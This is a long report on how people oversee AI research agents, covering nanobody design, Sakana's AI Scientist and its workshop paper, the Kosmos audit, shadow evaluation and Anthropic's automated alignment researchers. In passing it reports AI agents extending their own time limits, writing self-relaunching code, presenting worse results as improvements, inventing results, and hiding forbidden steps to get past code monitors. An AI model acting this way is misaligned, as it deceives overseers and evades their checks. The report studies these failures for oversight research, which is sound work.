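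The share of words that people write is a poor measure of their influence. An agenda that asks the agents to choose between modifying a known protein and inventing a new one takes one sentence, and everything they write afterwards depends on it. A word count also misses bench work, which adds no words. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in their commentary on the study, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, that the quality of the output depends heavily on how people formulate the agendas. If they are right, the 1% of words that people wrote may include some of the most important sentences in the project.

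The accounts also differ on how open the original question was. Stanford describes a request for a better basis for a COVID-19 vaccine and cites Zou's explanation that the agents chose nanobodies over ordinary antibodies from the start. CZ Biohub describes the question as "designing antibodies or Nanobodies" that bind the virus's spike protein. If CZ Biohub's description is right, people had already narrowed the problem to two options. The agents still made a real decision between them, and Zou gives a good reason for it (smaller molecules are easier to model), but it was a much smaller decision than Stanford's account suggests.

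### Ninety-two designs and two new binders

The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies. They used ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences, to suggest plausible mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each mutant would fit against the spike protein, and Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind. A weighted score combined these results, and repeated rounds of mutation and scoring produced 92 designs.

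Pak's laboratory then made and tested the mutant nanobodies. Bacteria produced more than 90% of them as soluble protein, so the mutations had rarely ruined the molecule. Two gained the binding the team wanted. One, a mutant of Nb21, bound the recent variants JN.1 and KP.3 and still bound the original Wuhan strain strongly. The other, a mutant of Ty1, bound JN.1, which Ty1 could not, and bound the Wuhan strain better than Ty1 did.

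Two successes in 92 is a rate of about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3% to 8%. Whether that is impressive depends on how many of 92 mutants of the same four nanobodies would have worked if chosen by a simpler method, such as the ESM score alone. A laboratory that can make 92 proteins at once can accept a low success rate either way.

The size of the batch also changes what human approval means. The laboratory appears to have made every design, so nobody had to choose a shortlist. The oncologists in the leukaemia study passed over 25 drugs whose effects remain unknown, but here the experiment separated the two useful designs from the rest. When testing is cheap enough, a person can approve the whole list and use the results to reject designs.

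Evidence that people caught errors is harder to find. Kim and colleagues credit the critic agents with finding and correcting mistakes in code and reasoning, and Zou told CZ Biohub that the critic was essential and reduced hallucinations. Kim and colleagues also call rigorous human oversight indispensable because the agents may produce incorrect content, but they give no example of an error that a person caught. The system keeps a transcript of every meeting, which may contain the evidence to settle this. Someone could count how many human comments corrected a fault, how many changed the direction of the work, and how many only told the agents to continue.

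The results so far concern binding. According to Stanford, the laboratory also tested whether the nanobodies bound to anything other than the spike protein and found that they didn't. Kim and colleagues list what still needs testing before any clinical use, including whether the nanobodies stop the virus from infecting cells, how long they last in the body, and whether they are safe. Zou's team has been returning the laboratory data to the agents to improve the designs, which would make laboratory testing a checkpoint during the design cycle as well as at its end.

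### Recording who decided what

*Reasoning in the loop* (2026) gives a better record of the human's role in a later antibody project, in which a researcher directed Anthropic's Claude and the company BigHat was the laboratory partner. The researcher set or accepted the objective, commented on the experiment design, and sometimes pushed for more exploration or analysis. The researcher also edited every message to BigHat and made the final design decisions jointly with the company.

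The project's journals hold 443 entries covering designs, analyses, findings and decisions, each marked with the agent process or researcher responsible. In the later rounds, the team recorded its predictions before running the experiments and scored them when the data arrived, so that no one could later mistake a lucky guess for a firm expectation. With similar entries for Robin, a reader could look up who chose the ten second-round drugs and what they expected.

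The researcher thought the human and AI contributions were roughly equal, and that the result would have been substantially worse without either. This is the judgement of one participant with an obvious stake in the answer. Even so, the human share is much higher than the 1% reported for the Virtual Lab, although people seem to have done similar kinds of things in both projects. Much of the difference probably comes from counting decisions instead of words.

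### Judgement or hands

Alongside the Robin and Co-Scientist papers, *Nature* published an editorial titled *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*. According to Nature Asia's press release, both teams see their systems as collaborators and expect a scientist always to be in the loop. A commentary in Stuff argues that AI systems can't be trusted with the whole scientific process because recent work has found fabricated references and misleading images.

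In FutureHouse's own announcement, by contrast, Rodriques and colleagues write that Robin generated all the hypotheses, experiment choices and data analyses, while people carried out the physical experiments. They describe the intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven".

Robin chose the disease mechanism, the type of test, the candidate drugs and the RNA experiment. Most of the recorded human decisions needed no special insight into macular degeneration. A competent technician following fixed rules could have ordered the top-ranked drugs, looked up their doses and bought whatever particles were in stock.

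But those decisions affected the result whether or not they required insight. The choice of particles determined what the laboratory measured, and the doses may have determined which drug won. The instructions to Finch shaped every number that Robin used to plan its next step. FutureHouse's claim that Robin made all the experiment choices is also wrong, since Robin chose outer segments and the laboratory used something else. In the Virtual Lab, the agendas and the limit on feasible ideas probably had the most influence, because they shaped all 92 designs. The human reanalysis of Robin's data had the least effect, although it sounds the most like scientific oversight.

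The editorial's title makes a broader claim than these two projects can support. Neither team ran its system without human input and compared the results, so we don't know how much worse the science would have been. The projects do show that the experiments couldn't have happened without people, but nobody disputes that. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands*, an opinion article from 2026, argues that the difficulty is keeping people meaningfully engaged with these systems and not simply present. In the ripasudil work, for example, people were present, but a fourfold disagreement about the main result still went unexplained.

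In a fairer test, one laboratory would follow the agent's plan exactly, while another could change the plan but would have to log each change with a reason. Comparing their results would show which human changes helped. This test would be expensive for drugs but practical for molecules such as aptamers, which cost a few dollars each.

Clinical Laboratory International reports that the Robin and Co-Scientist papers both call for firmer connections to automated laboratory platforms. At present, a person has to order the reagents and read the protocol before an experiment starts, which serves as a checkpoint. If an agent can send its plan straight to a robot, that checkpoint would disappear, and designers who want a person to approve experiments would have to build an approval step into the system.

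## Choosing which finished papers to submit

In machine learning research the experiment is usually a program, so an agent can get from an idea to a finished paper without waiting for anyone to supply lab materials. People may still decide which papers to submit. The best-documented case is Sakana AI's The AI Scientist. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, their *Nature* article on the system, that they "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage". This gave people a large say in which papers the reviewers saw, though nobody edited the papers. UBC Science, announcing the article in *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), nevertheless writes that the system can carry out research from beginning to end "all without the assistance of humans".

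### From templates to tree search

Sakana AI and researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia introduced the system in *The AI Scientist* (2024). In this first version, a person supplies a code template, a working program that trains a small model on a standard task. A language model proposes variations on it, scores each idea out of ten for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches the literature to discard ideas that already exist. A coding assistant then edits the template, runs up to five experiments, and makes up to four attempts to repair any that crash. The system writes a paper from its notes, and an automated reviewer scores the paper.

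The system's own scores were little help in choosing between ideas. In one published run, it gave 20 of its first 22 ideas a 9 for interest and the other two an 8.

The finished papers varied more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 25 complete papers from a template on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to perform well on new data long after it has mastered its training data. The automated reviewer gave them an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the best one a 5, a borderline accept. In some papers, the system also presented bad results as good. In one about models that generate data by removing noise, it reported a "3.3% improvement" on a dataset where the error had risen from 0.090 to 0.093.

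In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently assessed the 2024 version. Beel later wrote that they had found notable shortcomings, but he still considered the system a significant leap forward because it produced complete manuscripts with minimal human intervention.

When experiments exceeded the time limit set by the developers, the 2024 system also sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself. Human selection of finished papers comes too late to prevent such behavior, which occurs while experiments are running. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces examples of the system's edits and describes the setting as a "controlled sandbox", but the supplement to the *Nature* article reports "minimal direct sandboxing".

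*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) no longer needs a template. The system writes its first program itself, then works through four stages: a basic prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. At each stage it develops several versions of the experiment at once, as branches of a tree. It marks a version as buggy if the code crashes or if a model that can read images finds problems with the charts. It tries to repair some of the buggy versions and improves some of the others. A language model then picks the best version to start the next stage. A full run takes from a few hours to more than 15.

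### From 161 ideas to three papers

The team tested this version in 2025 at I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR workshop that invites papers on the limits of deep learning and on ideas that failed. The workshop's organisers, the ICLR leadership and a university ethics board approved the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. The team agreed beforehand to withdraw its papers whatever the outcome, because the field had not settled how to treat AI-written research.

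The supplement to the *Nature* article counts what the system produced on the way to each submission.

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared with the next paper) | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise and calibration | 25 (shared with the previous paper) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 |

Yamada and colleagues had earlier reported far fewer ideas, about forty in two equal batches. The difference matters most for the pest paper, whose idea was one of either about twenty or 136.

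People filtered the output three times. They first chose ideas that fitted the workshop's theme and that the system seemed able to carry out. They then dropped experiments whose code failed or did not test the stated hypothesis. Finally, they checked the drafts for broken citations, missing or repeated figures, unclear legends and excess length, most of which a program could check.

The published accounts differ on how much judgement the final choice required. Lu and colleagues list correct formatting as the criterion for the manuscript. Yamada and colleagues write that they inspected each draft's "overall coherence and scientific quality". Sakana AI writes in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that it submitted the three papers it thought were best, taking diversity into account. If the second and third accounts are right, experienced researchers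 were predicting what other researchers would like, which is a much bigger contribution than checking for missing figures.

People also seem to have stepped in before the end. Yamada and colleagues describe one manuscript per run, but eight attempts cannot yield 24 drafts at that rate. More likely, the team chose one of the eight experiments and the system then wrote it up 24 times. If so, the team approved the experiment before the system wrote it up, although the software did not require approval.

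For the pest paper, people also rewrote the prompt to favour practical fields such as agriculture and public health, and chose suitable public datasets.

### One paper above the threshold

The paper on compositional regularization received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which placed it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance. The organisers told the team that they would very likely have accepted the first paper, but they never formally did so. Sakana AI acknowledges that the organisers skipped the meta-review, the last step at which they could have rejected the paper, because they knew the team would withdraw it.

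Lu and colleagues give the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%, against 32% for the main ICLR conference. At 70%, three average submissions would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, with about two expected. One acceptance out of three is therefore slightly disappointing, though average papers would still get one or none 22% of the time. The team's own reviewers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

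The workshop's theme probably helped. Most research ideas fail, and papers about failed ideas are usually hard to publish, but the organisers were asking for them. Sakana AI defends the choice by arguing that science needs a place to publish negative results. That is a good reason to hold such a workshop, but passing its review is little evidence of whether the system can find something that works.

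### How selection changes the success rate

In EMEA Tribune's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, called Sakana's result "a bit misleading" because people had picked the outputs they thought might be accepted.

An example with invented numbers shows how much selection can matter. Suppose a system writes 40 papers, of which reviewers would accept four. If the team submits three at random, the chance of at least one acceptance is 28%. Now suppose the team first reads all 40 and likes 12 of them, including three of the four that reviewers would accept. If it submits three of those 12 at random, the chance of at least one acceptance rises to 62%. The expected acceptance rate for submitted papers rises from 10% to 25%, even though the system is the same.

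Lu and colleagues reply that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others and at greater cost. This is a good answer to the claim that people wrote the successful paper, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed, not how often it would. They compare themselves to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit.

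That standard is easy to meet, because any system that sometimes succeeds will meet it after enough attempts. At the invented 10% rate, 22 random submissions would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Automatic selection can have the same effect, as in AutoResearchClaw's best-of-three runs.

Nobody knows how many of the other 34 drafts would have passed. The team and the organisers had agreed on three submissions to avoid overburdening reviewers. But the team could have paid outside researchers to review a few of the rejected drafts, picked at random, alongside the chosen three, without telling them which were which. Even so, the team disclosed more about its selection than many of the developers in Ding and colleagues' survey.

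### Carl and Zochi

Two other companies also sent work by AI systems to human peer review around the same time. On 3 March 2025, the Autoscience Institute announced that its research agent, Carl, had had multiple papers accepted (R&D World, 2025). According to Sakana AI, humans wrote the related-work sections, polished the language, and edited the citations and formatting. The papers went to ICLR's Tiny Papers track, which aims to be inclusive. Sakana AI says they were accepted even though the reviewers' average recommendation was to reject.

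Intology presents its system, Zochi, as part of a "human-AI collaboration". According to the supplement to the *Nature* article, people steered Zochi's experiments and made the figures for its papers.

Both descriptions come from a competitor that wanted to show its own system was more autonomous. According to the supplement, neither system is openly available, which makes it hard to tell what else people did.

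These forms of help affect the evidence differently. The people who worked with Zochi changed the research itself, so an acceptance would be a success for both them and the system. Carl's editors, on this account, changed the presentation, which can matter a lot when a reviewer has only a short paper to judge. Sakana AI's team left the text alone but chose its submissions from a much larger set of papers. "Fully AI-generated" is a fair description of its paper, but a lightly edited paper picked at random from a system's output would be better evidence of what that system usually produces.

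### What the workshop reviewers missed

The paper that passed was about whether a network can learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on arithmetic expressions. It added a penalty for large changes in the network's embeddings (the numbers that represent each item) from one step to the next. The penalty did not improve performance on new expressions and sometimes made it worse.

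Yamada and colleagues inspected the paper and its code themselves. They published two of the three workshop reviews in full and summarised all three.

| Problem | Team's inspection | Workshop reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No clear reason why the penalty should help | Found | Found |
| Narrow tests | Found: only short, synthetic sequences | Found: only one kind of task and network |
| Unclear which part of the network the penalty affects | Found | Missed; one reviewer misread it |
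| About 57% overlap between test and training data | Found in the code | Not mentioned |
| LSTM credited to a 2016 textbook, not its 1997 inventors | Found | Not mentioned |
| Caption that misread a chart, and a claim that another chart contradicted | Found | Not mentioned |

The team worried that readers would think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states (its running memory of the sequence), when it applied to the embeddings. One of the two published reviewers made this mistake, gave the paper a 7, and was fairly confident in the assessment. The other gave it a 6 and chose a confidence level that means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

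The data overlap is the most serious problem. The system generated the training and test expressions at random without removing duplicates, so the network could answer many test questions from memory. This makes it harder to detect any benefit from a penalty meant to help with unfamiliar expressions. The negative result that the reviewers praised could therefore come partly from a faulty test. The reviewers could hardly have noticed the duplicates from a four-page paper unless its author had counted and reported them.

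The team did have the code. One of its filters was supposed to remove experiments that did not faithfully test their hypotheses, and several team members checked code while choosing the submissions. The published accounts do not make clear whether the team found the overlap before or after submitting the paper. Either the filter missed it, or the team decided it was acceptable for a workshop.

### Letting a model judge the papers

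Nobody would need to read dozens of drafts if a model could judge the papers reliably. Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer that uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five reviews of a paper and then combines them into one decision. This reviewer is newer than the version that Schmidgall and colleagues adapted for Agent Laboratory.

The team tested the reviewer by comparing its decisions on human-written ICLR papers with the conference's own. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of conference-accepted papers that the reviewer accepted and the share of conference-rejected papers that it rejected. A reviewer that rejected everything would score 50%. The human benchmark came from a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees independently judged the same papers.

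| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The model's training data may have included the older papers and their decisions, but not those from 2025. The drop from 69% to 66% is within the margin of error, so memorization probably didn't help the model much.

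Lu and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs about as well as people, and its balanced accuracy is similar, although the model and the human committee judged different sets of papers. The human committee rejected many papers that the other committee had accepted, while the model accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Accepting bad papers is the worse error when choosing among machine-written papers, because most of them are weak. If 10 papers in 100 deserved acceptance and the 2025 rates applied, the model would accept about 8 good papers and 47 bad ones, while a committee with the human rates would accept about 5 good ones and 15 bad ones.

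The model's strictness also depends heavily on its instructions. In the team's tests on older papers, more positive wording raised the share of rejected papers it accepted from 45% to 88%, and more negative wording lowered that share to 18%.

The Automated Reviewer could be right about two thirds of the time on human papers and still do much worse on papers by a system like The AI Scientist. A human author who writes clearly, compares the method with sensible alternatives and reports a full set of ablations has usually done careful work, so a reviewer can do fairly well by looking for these signs. A language model can produce the same signs whether or not the experiment was sound. Machine-written papers also contain faults that are probably rare in human ones, such as invented experimental details, which the Automated Reviewer may miss because it sees only the finished paper.

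There is little direct evidence either way. With its standard instructions, the Automated Reviewer rejected all three workshop submissions. After the team recalibrated it for a workshop, it accepted only the one that the human reviewers had liked. That is encouraging, but picking one of the three at random would have given the same result a third of the time. In the team's detailed study of the paper on removing noise, the Automated Reviewer raised valid concerns but only partly caught the main weaknesses, which required knowledge of the field to see.

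*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists* (2026) describes a benchmark in which several AI models review papers from four research systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist. Using several models guards against any one model's quirks, but they may all favor the same things.

This uncertainty also affects a larger claim in the *Nature* article. Lu and colleagues report that The AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer models, and they expect the trend to continue, but the scores behind it come from the Automated Reviewer. Newer models may well do better research, but they may also be better at writing papers that another model scores highly. Human reviewers could help distinguish these explanations by scoring a random sample of papers from older and newer models, with access to the code and without knowing which model wrote which.

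## Expert review after a long autonomous run

The workshop reviewers who judged Sakana AI's papers saw a few pages per paper and no code. In some other projects, an agent works alone for hours or days, and an expert then receives its report along with the code it ran and the sources it cited. The expert can no longer change the run but can decide which of its findings to believe.

### From two hundred tasks to a few reports

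Edison Scientific designed Kosmos for this kind of review. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and Kosmos works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it runs up to ten data-analysis and literature-search tasks. Summaries of the results go into a shared "world model", a structured record that Kosmos uses to choose the next tasks. A literature search can therefore follow up a finding from an earlier data analysis. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports.

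Mitchener and colleagues report that an average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, involving 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. No reviewer will read all of that, but every statement in a report cites either a paper or a notebook containing code and its output. A reviewer who doubts a number can open the analysis behind it, which averages about 250 lines.

These links lead from a claim to its evidence, so they are little help in finding analyses that produced no claim. Suppose each of the 166 analyses tested for one relationship that doesn't exist, using the usual 5% significance threshold. About eight would appear significant by chance. A report on those eight would link to eight correct calculations, so a reviewer who checked every link would find nothing wrong unless she also counted the other 158 analyses.

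Many systems make that count impossible. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues classified, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A seed fixes the random choices a program makes, and a trace records the steps it took. With the code alone, a reviewer can learn what the agent could do, but not how many attempts preceded the one it reported.

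### The audit of Kosmos

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. This is a stricter test than reading the agent's notebook, because someone who follows the agent's code can easily repeat its mistake. However, it does not test whether the citations are correct, and a true statement could still cite the wrong notebook.

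The published percentages imply the counts in this table.

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The synthesis statements did worst, though readers most want to rely on them because they interpret what the analyses and papers mean together. There were only 19 of them, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 34% to 80%. Even so, if the statements were independent, a gap as large as the one between synthesis and data analysis would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. They probably weren't entirely independent, because they came from just three reports.

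A synthesis can be wrong because its reasoning is bad or because a statement it relies on is wrong. The other two types of statement were accurate 84% of the time overall. If a synthesis depended on three such statements, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 60% of the time. Small errors earlier in the run could therefore account for most of the failures, even if Kosmos isn't especially weak at interpreting results. The published audit doesn't separate these causes, which matters because checks during the run could reduce the earlier errors but would do much less about bad reasoning in the synthesis.

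In one of the featured runs, Kosmos drew a conclusion that its data couldn't support. It analysed chemicals in the brains of mice that had cooled into a protective, torpor-like state, and closely reproduced an unpublished human analysis, which suggested that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos then tried to rule out that the cells were making new ones from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data can't settle this, because they record amounts at a single time, not production rates. An expert reading the finished report could see the claim, but to warn against it before the run, she would have had to foresee this particular use of the data.

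The audit form had only two verdicts, so a true but scientifically uninteresting statement counted as accurate. The 79.4% therefore measures correctness but not scientific value.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and researchers who wrote that paper review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer. The reviewers were unusually well prepared because they had already spent months on the same questions and knew where the difficulties were.

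The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables. Distribution shift occurs when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate computing budget.

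The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and compiled full papers. People fixed a bug in the surrounding software, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite. The reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the shift paper 1, and rejected both.

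The next table lists their main objections. The timing of each fault comes from the agents' logs where they record it, and is otherwise inferred from the kind of fault. The last column is a judgement about what an earlier review could have done, because nobody reran the projects with checkpoints.

| Objection | Paper | When the fault arose | Could an earlier checkpoint have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
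| Hand-picked traits and small, poorly justified training data | Personas | Experiment design | Yes, from the plan |
| A measure that might be circular | Personas | Experiment design | Yes, if the reviewer asked how it worked |
| A few failed signals taken as proof that none could work | Shift | First fourteen hours, when the agent gave up its early ideas | Yes, but only at a stop before it gave them up |
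| Little contribution beyond earlier work | Shift | After the change to a negative result | Probably, if a specialist reviewed the new direction |
| Dense, heavily hedged writing | Both | Drafting and revision | Yes, but a late review is soon enough |

Approving the hypotheses would not have saved either project, because both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The projects went wrong when the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The shift agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. It never changed course again, although it had more than 100 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

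At most gates described so far, a person decides whether the work may go forward. In these two projects, the consequential decision was to give something up, and a system that requires approval only before the next stage would have let the agents do so on their own. Even AutoResearchClaw's CoPilot schedule leaves decisions about changing direction to the software.

Kirgis and colleagues added a gate after their agents settled too early in pilot runs. The agents could not start writing during the first 48 hours unless a subagent rated their exploration as sufficient. They still committed early. The gate was not much of an obstacle because another copy of the model could waive it, but a human gatekeeper would have needed to know the field well enough to see that the tests were too weak.

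Automated reviewers raised many of the human experts' objections earlier, while there was still time to act on them. Fifteen rounds of self-review never produced an acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools. These runs lacked a reviewer with the authority to make the agent start over. It is unclear whether the automated reviewers could fill that role, because they rejected both papers and nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one.

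Two projects is a very small sample, and the reviews were not blind. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also solved the same problems in their own way and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They reran the shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw mostly the same failures, so a fault in the original software is a less likely explanation. They plan further tests with newer models.

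A few problems appear only in the logs, so a reviewer who read only the finished paper would have had no reason to suspect them. The team found five cases in which subagents invented or misreported results. The main agent caught all five, so none reached the papers. In one run, the agent also saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's code repository.

### OpenScientist and the empty cells

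*OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, preprint, March 2026) describes an open-source system for biomedical data that works through ten cycles of analysis by default. Domain experts on the research team examined four featured case studies.

| Case | Data | Main result | Faults the experts describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease | 325 people | The best single marker matched the one in a separate human analysis | Empty cells read as zeros, duplicate records, wrong threshold (in early runs) |
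| Survival and blood proteins | 500 people | Proteins predicted survival better than age and sex alone | Overconfident explanations, some key papers missed |
| Neurons with tangles of tau protein | Brain cells from 8 donors | A proposed reason for altered acidity inside the cells | Cells from one donor treated as unrelated, tiny effects given weight |
| Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | 99 samples, then 162 | Three of four hypotheses held in a second dataset | Incomplete rejection of hypotheses in randomised data |

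The errors in the Alzheimer's study are a good test of what a reviewer can trace at the end of a run. OpenScientist read missing brain scan data as zeros, so it counted participants with no scan on record as having a negative one. It also counted duplicate records as separate participants and replaced the study's own threshold for a positive scan with one from the literature. The experts found these errors over ten runs, while they were still learning to use the system. They then removed the duplicates and wrote explicit instructions on how to handle the other two problems.

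Roberts and colleagues also checked every script in this study against the reported results and found that they all matched. That check can't reveal the empty-cell error, because a report can match the output of code that processes the data incorrectly. The experts had two advantages that most reviewers of a single report lack: they could compare ten runs, and a human team had analysed the same participants. A brief stop after the data were loaded would have been a much easier safeguard. A person who knows how many participants had scans needs only a table of positive, negative and missing results to see that something is wrong.

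In the neuron study, OpenScientist included the gene TMEM175 in its proposed mechanism because the gene's activity differed significantly between cells with and without tangles. The difference was only about 1.2% (a log2 fold change of −0.018). With enough cells, a difference that small can pass a significance test and still have no biological importance. The experts criticised the system for putting significance ahead of effect size. No reviewer could have caught this from the plan, which was an ordinary comparison of gene activity, but a reviewer could easily spot it in a report that prints the effect size beside the test result.

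For the myeloma study, the team shuffled the disease-stage labels in a copy of the second dataset to remove any real relationship with stage. A sound analysis should find almost nothing there. Roberts and colleagues write in the results that the three hypotheses supported by the real data had no support in the shuffled data, but they write in the discussion that some hypotheses remained statistically supported in randomised data. They do not reconcile the two statements.

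They also seem to have let through a faulty conclusion about the fourth hypothesis, that the decisive step in the disease comes after an early precursor condition. OpenScientist rejected it because the step from healthy cells to the precursor altered more genes than the later step. The counts were 615 and 268 in the real data, and 112 and 27 in the shuffled data. Roberts and colleagues treat the agreement as replication and call the result a genuine biological insight. But shuffled labels carry no information about the disease, so something else, such as the number of samples in each group, may be producing the same ordering in both datasets. This error was in the conclusions, where a reviewer at the end of a run should have the best chance of finding it.

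The team has since added a "co-investigate" mode, in which a scientist can give feedback during the analysis. They suggest it as a remedy for the system's narrow focus in the neuron study, where it concentrated on part of the question.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested whether its models can do some alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe agents that worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, presents this problem as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

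People chose the problem, and the agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results. According to NeuronFeed, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 started from different prompts so that they would not all converge on one solution, shared findings on a forum, and sent their ideas to a server for scoring. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23% in seven. This gap is the difference between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. Jengar's summary incorrectly calls the 97% a success rate, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the agents' ideas were good.

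The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), describes the checks more fully. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. People chose the behaviours, models and benchmarks. They limited each training run to about 30 minutes on one processor, banned the use of benchmark data, and kept one benchmark for each behaviour hidden. Within those rules, groups of five agents worked for up to 48 hours without human approval of any method.

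For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.4, the trained one scores 0.7 and the optimum is 1, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of their product, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two and none on the third scores zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. Using the geometric mean makes it harder to do well by exploiting one easy benchmark.

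Software handled the approvals. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper on its method, and the system froze the paper so that nobody could change the reasoning to fit the result. One monitor then checked the code for banned shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper. At least the first monitor used the same model as the agents, which raises the concern that Zhu and colleagues had about the gates in their economics system.

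Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 of the agents' runs for cheating and excluded 2.4%, or about 38. Most of the excluded runs fell into three categories. In some, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. In others, it built training data to imitate the benchmark. In the third category, it hid a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, so that the method would pass the automated review.

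A reviewer at a gate before training could catch the imitation data by reading the code that builds it. The concealed steps were an attempt to get past that gate, so finding them requires looking at what the agent did as well as what it submitted. Each of the repeated submissions is harmless by itself, and a reviewer can detect the cheating only by comparing it with the earlier ones. The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitoring detected, so a low figure may mean that the agents rarely cheated or that some of them hid it well.

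Honest selection can also inflate scores. Chen and colleagues note that the best method for each behaviour was picked from roughly 150, so its score is probably too high. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, following a bell curve, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. The hidden benchmarks are a good defence because the agents could not tune their methods to them, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten.

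The study also tested human input at the start. Researchers with AI safety experience supplied 30 ideas, and the team launched one run from each. On these tasks, the runs showed no detectable advantage over 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets of agents had read the same literature, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. The agents in the Kirgis study, however, seem to have needed a human to choose their direction. One obvious difference is that Chen and colleagues' agents received a meaningful score after every attempt, while those on the persona and shift questions had to judge for themselves whether they were making progress.

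Chen and colleagues chose measurable problems partly to reduce the chance that flawed human judgement would let errors through. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research also includes important tasks without clear criteria for success. On these tasks, an automated programme could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, which could create false confidence even if no agent were trying to deceive anyone. The Kirgis reviewers did notice the errors in the work they reviewed, but they had already answered the questions themselves, which nobody reviewing work on an open problem will have done.

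### Which errors each kind of review can catch

Stage review and end-of-run review are good at different errors.

| Kind of error | Review between stages | Review after the run | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong question | Strong, if someone reviews changes of direction as well as the first plan | Can recognise it, but the run is already wasted | The search for a shift detector that became an argument against detectors |
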